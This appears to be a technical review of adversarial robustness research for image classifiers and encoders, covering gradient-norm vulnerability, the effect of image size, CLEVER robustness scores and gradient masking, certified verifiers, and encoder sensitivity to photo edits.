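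The team then attacked every network with PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 gray levels. They recorded the adversarial vulnerability, the proportion of images whose predicted class an attack can change. When they plotted vulnerability against the average gradient norm at the input, the results for all the training methods fell close to a single curve. Gradient penalties and adversarial training also gave equivalent trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability. The team also tested ten of the networks with other attacks. These gave quite different levels of vulnerability, but vulnerability rose almost linearly with the gradient norm for every attack.

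This is good evidence that the gradient norm can rank networks by vulnerability, at least when they share a design and a training set. It is weaker evidence that the norm can rank unrelated networks, because the networks tested differed mainly in how strongly training had suppressed their gradients. The attacks also used gradients, so a network with masked gradients could have done well on both measures without being robust.

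The norm is less reliable for predicting the size of the damage. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients at the original images were on average half as large as those nearby, so real attacks did about twice the predicted damage. Szymkowiak and colleagues found the opposite error when they checked ODIN, with real changes smaller than the gradient predicted. The two results are compatible because ODIN's shift raises the classifier's confidence whereas an attack raises the loss, but neither supports treating the lemma as an exact prediction.

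A gradient also describes only one dangerous direction. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for others in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they found the smallest perturbation that changed the predicted class, then the smallest at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, grew slowly and smoothly with each direction. For an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations became noticeable only beyond about the 50th direction.

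A purely linear classifier with ten classes could not behave like this, because its decision depends on only nine independent differences between class scores. Without limits on pixel values, each smallest perturbation would stay within the nine-dimensional space of input changes that affect those differences. The same search would use up that space after at most nine steps, and no perturbation orthogonal to the earlier ones could change the class. The many additional directions probably come from the network's nonlinearity, which the gradient at the original image doesn't capture. Paiton and colleagues may have underestimated some distances between these directions, because they left out random directions that reached the limits of the pixel range before the decision boundary.

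They also found that adversarial training moved the boundary further away and flattened it, and that the training method affected distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy did. This fits the 2019 finding that different networks become less vulnerable as training reduces their gradients. But a flatter boundary is not the same as a more linear embedding. In the experiments of Szymkowiak and colleagues, adversarial training did not widen the range over which the Jacobian predicted how far an embedding would move.

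Work on gradient penalties continues, partly to save computation. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Tiana C., 2026) computes adversarial perturbations directly from the network's weights, without differentiating with respect to the input. On the MNIST digits, adversarial training with 40 gradient steps took 8.7 times as much computation as this method. The method relies on the network being roughly linear near each image, so it is meant for small perturbations.

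*DeepDefense* (2025) instead trains the input gradient to point along the input itself, so that perturbations at right angles to the image have no first-order effect on the loss. By the lemma, however, changing the gradient's direction but not its length does not change the worst-case increase under a length limit. To cause that increase, the adversary would have to perturb the image along itself, making the whole picture brighter or darker. The alignment therefore helps only to the extent that such changes are harmless or easy to notice.

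### Why larger images are easier to attack

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also explained why networks have such large gradients in the first place. Consider a single neuron connected to d pixel values. Designers usually give its initial weights a variance of 1/d, so that the output has about the same variance however many inputs there are. A typical weight then has size 1/√d. If an adversary changes every pixel value by e in the direction of its weight's sign, the d contributions add up to about

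e × d × 1/√d = e√d.

By this reasoning, a network for 224 by 224 colour images starts out seven times as vulnerable as one for 32 by 32 images, because it has 49 times as many inputs. Earlier predictions of growth in proportion to d did not account for the weights shrinking as d grows. Designers can't solve the problem by making the initial weights even smaller, because the signal would then die out on its way through a deep network.

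Counting paths extends the result to deep ReLU networks. The derivative of an output with respect to one input is a sum over every path between them, and each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if a ReLU on the path is off. Squaring the sum and averaging over the random weights makes the cross terms vanish. A neuron with n inputs has weights of variance 2/n, and its ReLU is on about half the time, so each neuron on a path contributes a factor of 1/n.

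The product of these factors equals the probability of following that path in a random walk from the output back to the input, where each step picks one of the neuron's n inputs with equal chance. The walk ends at one of the network's d inputs, so their probabilities add up to 1 and average 1/d. The squared derivative for each input is therefore about 1/d, whatever the depth, width or arrangement of the layers. The proof applies to random weights and does not cover skip connections. Average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean, is an exception that makes the gradients smaller.

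The growth with √d persisted after training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained similar networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy was the same at all sizes, but ‖∇ₓℓ‖₁ on test images rose in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. PGD training weakened the trend and, at high strengths, removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about the same strength.

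The attacks in this experiment changed pixel values by at most 0.08% of the range, or about 0.2 gray levels. Saving the attacked image in an ordinary file would round these changes away, so the experiment is a clean test of the theory but doesn't demonstrate a realistic threat. The dependence on image size was much the same when the team shrank real photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, which rules out copied pixels as the cause.

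In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) confirmed the trend with a wider range of architectures, including some designed for robustness. They shrank the same high-resolution pictures to several sizes and found that the distortion an attack needed to reach a given success rate fell as resolution rose. Forcing the network to choose a particular wrong class took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and the difference narrowed at higher resolutions.

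Their study also weakens a rival explanation that attributes adversarial images to the geometry of high-dimensional data. In a cube with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to the edge of any region that fills less than half the cube. If the images of each class were spread smoothly through the cube, most would lie near a decision boundary, even with a perfect classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the share of the space that real classes occupy shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, so the images are not spread smoothly, yet attacks still become easier. They leave open whether the cause is the architecture or some interaction between geometry and data.

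*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that a single small gradient step can change the prediction of a two-class convolutional network with random weights, which is a stronger result than showing that the gradient is steep. For an input x most of whose values are not close to zero, a step with a length of the order of ‖x‖/√d is enough with probability at least 95%. Even a random linear classifier typically requires a perturbation of about this length, so the result is essentially the best possible.

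Daniely and Mehalel address a step that the first-order lemma leaves out, which is to show that the gradient stays large enough for the input to cross the boundary. Suppose the output has size at most a and its gradient has norm at least C. They prove that the gradient is likely to change by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Following the gradient over that distance then changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign of the output reverses. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how their widths change and a smooth activation in place of ReLU. It also doesn't cover training, which could in principle remove the weakness.

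### Random and chosen perturbations

To first order, the square root of d is also the ratio of worst-case to average-case sensitivity. A perturbation of length r in a random direction changes the loss by an amount with mean zero and standard deviation r‖∇ₓℓ‖₂/√d. A perturbation of the same length along the gradient changes the loss by r‖∇ₓℓ‖₂, which is √d times the typical random change. For a 224 by 224 colour image, d is 150,528 and the factor is about 388.

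Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one gray level has a length of about 388 gray levels, because it changes all 150,528 pixel values. A perturbation aligned with the loss gradient has about the same first-order effect on the loss with a length of only one gray level, because the contributions of its pixel changes all have the same sign, while those of the noise mostly cancel.

The gap is smaller for a whole embedding, where the Jacobians that Szymkowiak and colleagues computed imply a factor of 130 to 220. This is because an embedding has many coordinates, and random noise can move it in several directions at once, whereas a loss is a single number and responds to only one input direction to first order.

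Even with a large gap between the typical and the worst-case response, one could stand in for the other if the loss were exactly linear around every image. Both would then be proportional to ‖∇ₓℓ‖₂, and noise tests would rank networks in the same order as attacks under a length limit. In practice, noise strong enough to have a visible effect lies far outside the linear range. It tests the network in regions that a small attack never reaches, so the two rankings can differ.

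### Sensitivity and accuracy on new images

Much of the evidence for average-case sensitivity concerns generalisation. Novak and colleagues trained 2,160 fully connected networks that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, and compared each network's average Jacobian norm on test images with its generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. Networks with smaller norms tended to have smaller gaps. The researchers also compared pairs of networks that differed in one choice, such as training on correct or random labels, or training with or without shifted copies of the images. In each comparison, the choice that gave better generalisation also gave a smaller Jacobian norm.

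A network's sensitivity also depends on the input at which it is measured. Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian norm of a network trained on MNIST along ellipses through the space of possible images. On an ellipse through three training digits, the norm fell sharply near each digit, and it was lower between digits of the same class than between digits of different classes. On random ellipses, far from any digit, the norm showed no such dip. A sensitivity score computed on random inputs may therefore have little to do with the network's behaviour on real ones.

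The Jacobian norm was much less reliable for single images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some other misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. The norms were computed from the Jacobian of the class probabilities, which hardly change as the input changes when a network is confidently wrong.

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by measuring the raw scores, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. They added Gaussian noise to the input and computed the variance of the mean change across the scores. For a range of convolutional networks trained on part of CIFAR-10, the logarithm of this variance had a correlation of 0.97 with the logarithm of the test loss. In a separate comparison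 of four common architectures, the correlations with test loss were lower:

| Measure | Raw scores | Class probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Response to random noise | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.41 | 0.12 |

The noise measure also took less than a tenth of the computing time. The table appears to contradict Novak and colleagues, who found the probabilities more informative than the raw scores. However, they used fully connected networks and compared them by the gap in accuracy rather than by test loss.

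That difference matters because test loss depends on the scale of the raw scores. Halving every score leaves each prediction the same but changes the loss and cuts the noise measure to a quarter, so part of the 0.97 could reflect scale alone. The measure also relies on the mean change across the scores, even though adding the same amount to every score has no effect on the probabilities. The mean change can be informative only because it tends to grow and shrink along with the changes that do affect them.

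None of these generalisation experiments involved manipulated images, and low sensitivity does not always go with high accuracy. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks on enlarged CIFAR-10 images with little or no protection, the test error kept falling throughout. But after about 50 passes through the training data, the gradient norm on test images and the networks' vulnerability to attack both began to rise. Test loss rose as well, so a measure that tracks test loss could have revealed the growing vulnerability, while one that tracks accuracy would not.

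The gradient norm kept falling on the training images, so a tester who used only those would have missed the problem. But Forouzesh and colleagues found that their noise measure was nearly the same on training and test images for the few architectures they checked. The model's confidence probably explains much of the difference. The loss gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, as it often does on training images, whereas the noise measure uses raw scores and doesn't involve the correct class.

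### A limit on error under random noise

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure prediction error under noise directly, without gradients or access to the network's interior. For noise of standard deviation σ, they define robustness as the smallest θ for which

P(error under noise ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α.

The error is the mean squared error over a whole data set, or a similar score for classifiers. With α set to 0.05, θ is estimated from repeated draws of noise, so the error under a new draw should be at or below θ about 95% of the time. Users can interpret θ more directly than a similarity score, but computing it requires correct answers for the test data.

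They tried the method on small networks for five data sets, adding noise to every numeric input and measuring σ in units of that input's standard deviation. The limit θ reached twice the noise-free error at σ = 0.15 for MNIST and 0.30 for a breast cancer data set. For heart disease, it had not quite reached twice the noise-free error at σ = 1. For a network that predicts cancer death rates from the calendar year, it reached that level at only σ = 0.05.

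Levene and Harris nevertheless rank the cancer death network as the most robust of the five. Before ranking the networks, they rescale each error curve to run from 0 to 1, which keeps its shape but removes the size of the increase. The fitted curve for cancer deaths climbs late but levels off at about 240 times the noise-free error. The low noise-free error exaggerates that multiple, since the network had only 31 data points and was tested on the same points used to train it. Even so, a user who cares about the amount of error would do better to compare the values of θ than to rely on the ranking.

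The 95% figure covers random noise but not deliberately chosen perturbations. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 inputs, a perturbation in a uniformly random direction has less than a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of achieving even half the first-order loss increase of a perturbation of the same length aligned with the gradient, so repeated sampling will practically never find an attack.

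## CLEVER, a robustness score misled by flat gradients

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), a score that estimates how far away an image's nearest adversarial image must be, without running an attack. The estimate comes from randomly sampling points around the image to measure how steeply the classifier's scores change there.

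CLEVER was developed to estimate the minimum distortion, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's output. A successful attack gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation. A guarantee requires a lower bound, a distance within which no attack can succeed. At the time, exact methods worked only for very small networks, and multiplying the layers' gains gave lower bounds too small to be useful.

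### From a margin to a distance

The calculation starts from the margin g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x), where f_c is the raw score of the predicted class and f_j is the raw score of another class j. To change the answer to j, an attack has to bring the margin down to zero. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of g within a distance R of the image. The margin cannot fall by more than L per unit of distance, so no perturbation smaller than

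min(g(x) / L, R)

can change the answer to j. If the margin is 2 and the constant is 4, the margin cannot reach zero within a distance of 2/4 = 0.5, so the score is 0.5. The cap is necessary because L describes only the region within R of the image. With a constant of 0.2, the division would give 10, but Weng and colleagues set R to 5, so the score would be 5. For attacks that accept any wrong answer, they take the lowest score over all the other classes.

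The hard part is finding L, which is the largest gradient norm of g anywhere in the region. The algorithm draws 1,024 random points, computes the gradient norm with respect to the input at each, and keeps the largest. It repeats this 500 times. The largest of all 512,000 norms would probably still be too low, since the steepest point is unlikely to be among the samples. Weng and colleagues therefore fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 batch maxima. The probability that a maximum is at most y is then

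G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a,

so no value can exceed a, and the fitted a serves as the estimate of L. If the maxima crowd together between 3.6 and 3.9, for example, a might come out at 4.

According to extreme value theory, the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent samples can approach only three families of distribution, and CLEVER uses the reverse Weibull because it is the one with a finite upper bound. The theorem assumes that a limit exists. Weng and colleagues proved that the gradient norm of a network with one hidden ReLU layer takes only finitely many values, and the maxima of such a variable have no limit of this kind. The support for the fit is therefore empirical. On every network, the maxima passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for at least 93% of images, but the samples could fit well and still miss a steep region.

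Such a region could be close to the image. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit, 99.96% of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 1% of its radius. Nearly all the samples are therefore about 5 away from the image, while attacks typically succeeded at distances between 1 and 3.

For most of the 11 classifiers in the study, the average score was below the average distance of the Carlini–Wagner attack. One exception was an MNIST network with bounded ReLU units, whose output is constant above a fixed limit. When the target was the least likely class, this network's average score was 3.31, while the attack's average distance was 2.35. For the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, the score exceeded the attack's distance on up to 25% of images. A true lower bound cannot exceed the distance of a successful attack, so the estimates of L must have been too low in these cases. Bounded units have zero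 gradient above their limit, which may explain the MNIST result.

IBM's open-source library nevertheless includes CLEVER among its robustness metrics, as Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*.

### The staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how to make the score badly wrong for any network. The method puts a staircase function in front of the network that rounds every pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. Ordinary image files contain only such multiples, so the network gives the same answers on them and is about as easy to attack as before. But a staircase is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient at a random sample is zero with probability 1. The estimate of L is then 0, and the score rises to the cap, which in the example above would take it from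 0.5 to 5.

A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory does not cover the staircase. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the constant finite. A sample is less likely to land on a ramp if the ramps are narrower.

For CLEVER's settings, the ramps must be very narrow. Let r be the fraction of each step that the ramp takes up. The gradient at a sample is certain to be zero only if all 784 pixels are on flat parts. The 512,000 samples contain about 401 million pixel values, so on average about 401 million × r of them land on ramps. To keep the chance of even one below 1%, r must be at most about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Each step is 1/255 wide, so the ramp can be at most about 10⁻¹³ wide on a scale where white is 1.

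Much wider ramps would lower the score instead. Goodfellow's illustration uses r = 1/5, which would put about 157 pixels of every sample on ramps. Each ramp has slope 1/r, so the typical gradient norm would rise by a factor of about √5 and the score would fall by more than half. With very narrow ramps, a single pixel on a ramp could raise the estimate of L enough to drop the score almost to zero. The counterexample therefore works only if practically every sample misses every ramp.

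In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, which is hundreds of thousands of times the width of these ramps, so on a computer the smoothed staircase is in effect the original one. It is useful as a proof that the fault lies in the sampling. If L was 4 without the staircase, it can be as large as 4/r, or 1.6 × 10¹¹, with the ramps. Dividing the margin of 2 by this number gives a distance of about 10⁻¹¹, which is too small to be useful but is still a valid lower bound.

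### Gradient masking

The staircase is an example of gradient masking, in which a network resists attacks only because its gradients are useless. They may be zero, be very noisy or point in the wrong direction. An attack that follows them fails, but adversarial images still exist and another method can find them. Weng and colleagues designed CLEVER to be independent of any attack, but it relies on the same gradients that most attacks use.

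Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that rounding had reduced the gradients to zero in highly confident classifiers trained on voting data. With two classes and a margin m, the probability of the predicted class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). In 32-bit arithmetic, this rounds to exactly 1 once m exceeds about 17. The loss gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class, so it becomes zero on a correctly classified image. The study overcame the problem with a modified loss.

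Goodfellow's practical concern was that these failures can go unnoticed, because a high CLEVER score does not show whether the network is robust or its gradients have vanished. A separate check can help. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a defence for image classifiers, measured gradient norms and compared the slope that the gradient predicts in random directions with the actual change in the loss over small steps. An unmodified staircase would fail this check, because steps across its jumps change the loss while the gradient is zero. But *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, still lists gradient masking as a recurring pitfall and finds no single procedure that handles every kind of system.

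### The reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, answered that CLEVER uses raw class scores, so it is unaffected when the final probabilities saturate. This addresses the kind of rounding seen in the ballot classifiers, but not sigmoid units in hidden layers, which can saturate in the same way.

They also argued that sampling over a region is likely to escape a small masked area around the image. That is reasonable for a small area, but the staircase is flat almost everywhere. The samples also lie so far from the image that they can miss a steep area near it as easily as a flat one.

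For layers without useful gradients, they adopted Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The network still applies the rounding when it computes its scores, but backpropagation treats the rounding layer as if its output equalled its input, so the gradients are those of the network behind that layer. They tested this on DenseNet, an ImageNet classifier with 121 layers, using two transformations that mask gradients. Neither transformation inflated the score. When the target was the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 after reducing each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 after JPEG compression.

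This solves the staircase problem for a developer who knows the layer is there and has a good substitute for its gradient. Weng and colleagues intend CLEVER for people with full knowledge of the network, but the method does not help when nobody has noticed the masking. Weng and colleagues say the score will be reasonable "[u]nless backpropagation fails", and CLEVER cannot detect that failure.

With the substitute gradient, the theorem behind the score no longer applies. Reducing 8 bits to 3 turns a colour value of 31 into 0 but leaves 32 unchanged, so a change of one gray level can alter the network's input by 32. The substitute gradient ignores these jumps, so it cannot bound their effect. The reply also introduces a second-order score, which samples how quickly the gradient changes. Without the substitute, this score would also fail on the staircase, because both the gradient and its rate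 of change are zero on a flat step.

### Estimates and certified bounds

Goodfellow summed up the objection as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A certified lower bound rules out every successful attack within its distance, even if it is far below the true minimum, while an estimate may be much closer to that minimum but guarantees nothing. *LiST* (2026) states that, for a whole test set, certified accuracy is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the accuracy under any particular attack. An accuracy calculated from CLEVER scores may be higher or lower than any of these three.

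Even a small error in CLEVER can make a network seem more robust than it is. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER with a method that gives guaranteed bounds on the Lipschitz constant. CLEVER's estimates were on average about 1% lower, which makes the resulting robustness scores slightly too high. CLEVER also made a large overestimate. At one point in the training of a network with 3,000 neurons, it put the constant at about 127, although its estimates at all other points were below 4. Only comparison with the guaranteed method revealed the error.

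Within months, four of CLEVER's eight authors and four other researchers produced a certified alternative in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). Their method first calculates the range of values [l, u] that each neuron can receive when the input moves by up to a given distance. If the range includes zero, the ReLU could be on or off, so the method encloses it between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). For a range from −1 to 1, the lines are y/2 and (y + 1)/2, where y is the value the neuron receives. Combining the lines layer by layer gives bounds on the output that hold for every input within that distance. A search then finds the largest distance at which these bounds guarantee that the predicted class stays the same.

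The table gives average distances for this method, called Fast-Lin, on 100 MNIST digits. Each distance is the largest change allowed in any pixel value.

| Network | Fast-Lin (certified) | CLEVER (estimate) | Exact minimum | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 neurons each | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 3 layers, 20 neurons each | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| 3 layers, 1,024 neurons each | 0.022 | 0.072 | not feasible | 0.148 |

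On the small networks, CLEVER was closer to the exact minimum than Fast-Lin was, and its average stayed below that minimum, so it can be a good estimate on ordinary networks. For the largest network in the table, Fast-Lin's certified distance was about 300 times the one from the product of gains, but less than a sixth of the distance at which the attack succeeded.

### Guarantees in 2025 and 2026

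Researchers who need guarantees now mostly use verifiers, programs that try either to prove a property of a network or to find a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 competing teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, came from a team advised by Huan Zhang, a co-author of CLEVER. α,β-CROWN passes linear bounds through the network, much as Fast-Lin does, and when the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. The scoring discourages guessing by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one.

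Another approach is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known in advance. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses matrices that preserve length and other operations that never increase distances, so the product of the gains is at most 1, as in the scattering transform. It divides the margin by the Lipschitz constant, as CLEVER does, but this constant is proved, whereas CLEVER estimates it. On ImageNet, a model with 2 billion parameters classified 41.0% of images correctly, and 22.4% were guaranteed to stay correctly classified under any perturbation of length up to 1. A version trained for a length of 0.14 reached 57.0% and 41.2%. Randomized smoothing, the main alternative, averages a classifier's predictions over noisy copies of the input, and its guarantees hold only with high probability.

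Goodfellow's warning about computer arithmetic also applies to these methods. In earlier competitions, a numerical tolerance meant that judges could accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. In 2026, the organisers required the input of every counterexample to meet the specification exactly, but they acknowledged that cases very close to a boundary still depend on numerical details. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited such details by building networks that detect the order or precision of a computer's calculations. These networks misled every verifier tested.

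A certifier can also make the staircase error. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a toy network with tiny weights for which an existing program rounded the Lipschitz bound to 0. The program then certified every output as robust to perturbations of any size, although a very small change to an input near zero can switch its class. The paper's own certifier, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, gives a bound of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹² for the same network.

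## Image encoders under compression, blur and changes of exposure

Certified guarantees cover much smaller perturbations than ordinary photo editing produces. LipNeXt's guarantees on ImageNet cover perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 1. On a scale where white is 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 looks like faint grain, but its length is about 7.8 on a 224 by 224 colour image. Researchers test encoders on ordinary edits by applying the edits and measuring how far the embeddings move.

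In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four CLIP encoders and two DINOv2 encoders on nine kinds of edit: JPEG compression, changes of brightness and contrast, defocus blur, glass blur, elastic blur, fog, frost and Gaussian noise. Each edit had a range of strengths, such as JPEG quality settings from 30 to 70. Testing five evenly spaced strengths gave nearly the same score as testing many more. When the strengths were chosen at random, the score stabilized after about 20.

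### Scoring a whole range of edits

The similarity drop compares an original with one altered copy. Liu and colleagues wanted one score for a whole range of strengths, so they measured how widely the embeddings of all versions of an image spread out, counting the original as one of the versions. They scaled every embedding to length 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. They then set out five properties that a score should have:

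- It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means less robustness.
- Widening the range of edits never lowers it.
- It is 0 if every version has the same embedding as the original.
- It is 1 if the embeddings of some group of versions add up to zero, so that they balance around the centre of the sphere.
- Rotating the whole embedding space does not change it.

The comparison used three metrics. Let c be the smallest cosine similarity between the embeddings of any two versions of the image, and D the largest Euclidean distance between any two of those embeddings. The cosine metric is (1 − c)/2 and the Euclidean metric is D/2. The third metric, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings.

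The Euclidean metric is the square root of the cosine metric. For two vectors a and b of length 1,

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 2 − 2cos(a, b).

The two most distant embeddings are also the two least similar, so their distance D and cosine similarity c satisfy D² = 2 − 2c. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives D/2 = √((1 − c)/2). The two metrics always rank images in the same order, and Liu and colleagues left the Euclidean metric out of their experiments.

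Both of these metrics lack the fourth property. Three vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so their score should be 1. But the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, which gives a cosine metric of 1.5/2 = 0.75 and a Euclidean metric of about 0.87. DivergenceRadius gives 1, because a ball of radius 1 around the origin contains all three vectors and no smaller ball does. For any centre p, the squared distance from p to a vector v of length 1 is 1 − 2v·p + ‖p‖². The three vectors add up to zero, so the middle term averages to zero and the mean squared distance is 1 + ‖p‖². At least one vector is therefore at a distance of 1 or more from p.

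In practice the advantage is small. Jung's theorem implies that the radius of the smallest enclosing ball lies between D/2 and D/√2, where D is the largest distance between any two of the points, so DivergenceRadius is between 1 and about 1.41 times the Euclidean metric. No edit in the experiments came near the balanced case, and the cosine metric and DivergenceRadius led to the same conclusions.

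### Results for six encoders

Liu and colleagues measured DivergenceRadius on ImageNet, photographs of food and indoor scenes. To compare architectures, they paired CLIP encoders of roughly similar size. Vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and combine them through attention, had smaller radii than ResNets, which use convolutions, for all nine edits and all three sets of images. Size doesn't explain this result, because the smaller transformer has more parameters than its ResNet counterpart (86 million against 38 million), while the larger one has fewer (304 million against 420 million).

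Neither training method was better overall. CLIP and DINOv2 both include a ViT-L/14 transformer with the same architecture and size. The DINOv2 version was less sensitive to six edits, including JPEG compression, where its mean radius on ImageNet was 0.038, compared with 0.084 for CLIP. The CLIP version was less sensitive to elastic blur, frost and defocus blur. Under defocus blur, its mean radius was 0.108, compared with 0.146 for DINOv2.

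Larger CLIP encoders were generally more sensitive than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 encoder was less sensitive than the smaller one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training method determines whether larger encoders are more or less sensitive. However, the evidence for a trend is weak because each comparison involves only two sizes, and the two CLIP transformers also differ in patch size.

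The study concludes that the encoders are generally not robust, but the radii look small. If an image has a radius of r, any two of its versions have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − 2r², which is 0.986 for a radius of 0.084. The significance of this movement depends on how similar the encoder makes unrelated images. An encoder that places all images in a small part of the sphere will have small radii even if a slight blur moves an image past many of its neighbours. A comparison of radii between encoders doesn't account for this unless the tester divides each radius by that encoder's typical distance between different images.

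### Sensitivity as a predictor of accuracy

Liu and colleagues' central claim is that accuracy on edited images falls almost linearly as the score rises. They tested it with two classifiers. The first, a zero-shot classifier, picks the class name whose CLIP embedding is most similar to the image's CLIP ViT-L/14 embedding. The second, a linear probe, is a single-layer classifier trained on embeddings from the larger DINOv2 encoder. The table shows by how many percentage points each edit reduced accuracy.

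| Edit | ImageNet, CLIP | ImageNet, DINOv2 | Food101, CLIP | Food101, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Elastic blur | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
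| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| *Accuracy without edits* | *68.4* | *86.6* | *92.0* | *94.1* |

Across the nine edits, the correlation between the mean score and the mean loss of accuracy ranged from 0.89 to 0.94 for each combination of metric, classifier and dataset. The order of the edits was not exactly the same on both measures. For CLIP on ImageNet, defocus blur had the largest radius, but glass blur reduced accuracy more. In a third task, estimating the distance to each point in a room, frost had the largest radius for the DINOv2 encoder and also raised the error most, from 0.35 to 0.47. No other edit raised it by more than 0.04.

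Accuracy loss can grow linearly with the radius without being proportional to it. For CLIP on ImageNet, the mean radius under defocus blur is about 1.3 times the radius under JPEG compression (0.108 against 0.084), but the loss of accuracy is 2.5 times as large. A straight line through these two points reaches zero loss at a radius of about 0.07, so small movements of the embedding seem to be nearly harmless, and halving the radius could reduce the loss by much more than half.

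Liu and colleagues also looked for the relationship among images given the same edit. For the distance task, they sorted the images by score, divided them into four equal groups and plotted the averages, which lay roughly on a line. Averaging over a quarter of the images removes most of the variation between individual ones, so the plot shows little about any single image. They also fitted a line to half of the images and used it to predict performance on the other half, with small errors. For the classifiers, the line predicted accuracy on the edited images, not the accuracy lost to the edit, so an image that the classifier gets wrong even without an edit counts as evidence of damage. If unclear images are both harder to classify and more sensitive, the score will appear to predict the effect of an edit when it partly reflects how hard the image was to classify before the edit.

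The correlations show that, for a given encoder and task, edits that move the embeddings further tend to do more damage. This may be partly because some edits are more severe than others. A strong blur removes more of the picture than a slight change of contrast, so a measure that compared only the pixels might also have ranked the edits well. None of these tests shows whether the score can identify the more robust of two encoders, because each task used one encoder, and the two sets of classification results differ in the encoder, its training method and the type of classifier.

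The choice of edits matters too. De Silva and colleagues, whose edits included blends of several pictures and adversarial perturbations, found that plain embedding distance did not predict search failures. All nine edits in the Liu study degrade or distort a single picture, and the relationship may hold only for edits of this kind.

### Chest X-rays and two repairs

In a smaller study, Mansur and colleagues compared four encoders on the same task. They left the encoders unchanged and used 78,468 chest X-rays to train a small network, called a predictor, and a linear classifier on top of each. Besides noise, brightness and contrast, they tested two attacks that need only the system's outputs. SPSA tries small random changes and uses the results to estimate which direction moves the embedding furthest. The Boundary Attack starts with a change large enough to alter the prediction, then shrinks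 it step by step while keeping the prediction altered.

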